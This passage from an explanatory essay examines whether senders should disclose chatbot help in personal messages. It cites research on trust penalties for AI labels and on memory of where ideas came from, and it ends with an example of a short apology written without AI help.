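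The penalty may also depend on whether other senders disclose. Diamond describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles. Readers trusted the profiles about as much when all of them had an AI label as when none did, but when only some had one, readers trusted the labeled ones less. A sender who discloses alone may therefore lose trust that they would mostly keep if everyone disclosed. Senders who don't disclose get credit for effort they didn't make, so they have little reason to be the first to disclose.

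Even senders who are willing to disclose their use of AI may not be able to do so accurately. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at remembering where an idea or text had come from if they had used AI.

A "written with AI" label also doesn't show how much effort the sender made. A researcher profile from Ohio State University describes evidence that people often put more effort into refining AI-assisted messages than into messages they write alone. Someone who types five words a minute on a speech device may spend longer correcting a drafted apology than Priya would spend writing one from scratch. If Priya sees only the label, she may conclude that this person didn't care enough to write the apology themselves.

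Honesty is still a reason to disclose chatbot use when the recipient would otherwise credit the sender with effort they didn't make. The worker can avoid the problem by writing a short apology unaided: "Sorry about Saturday. I forgot, and you missed your sister's party. I'll do your next two Saturdays." This takes less than a minute to type, so it proves little about effort. But the worker will have to work those two Saturdays whether or not a chatbot drafted the message.
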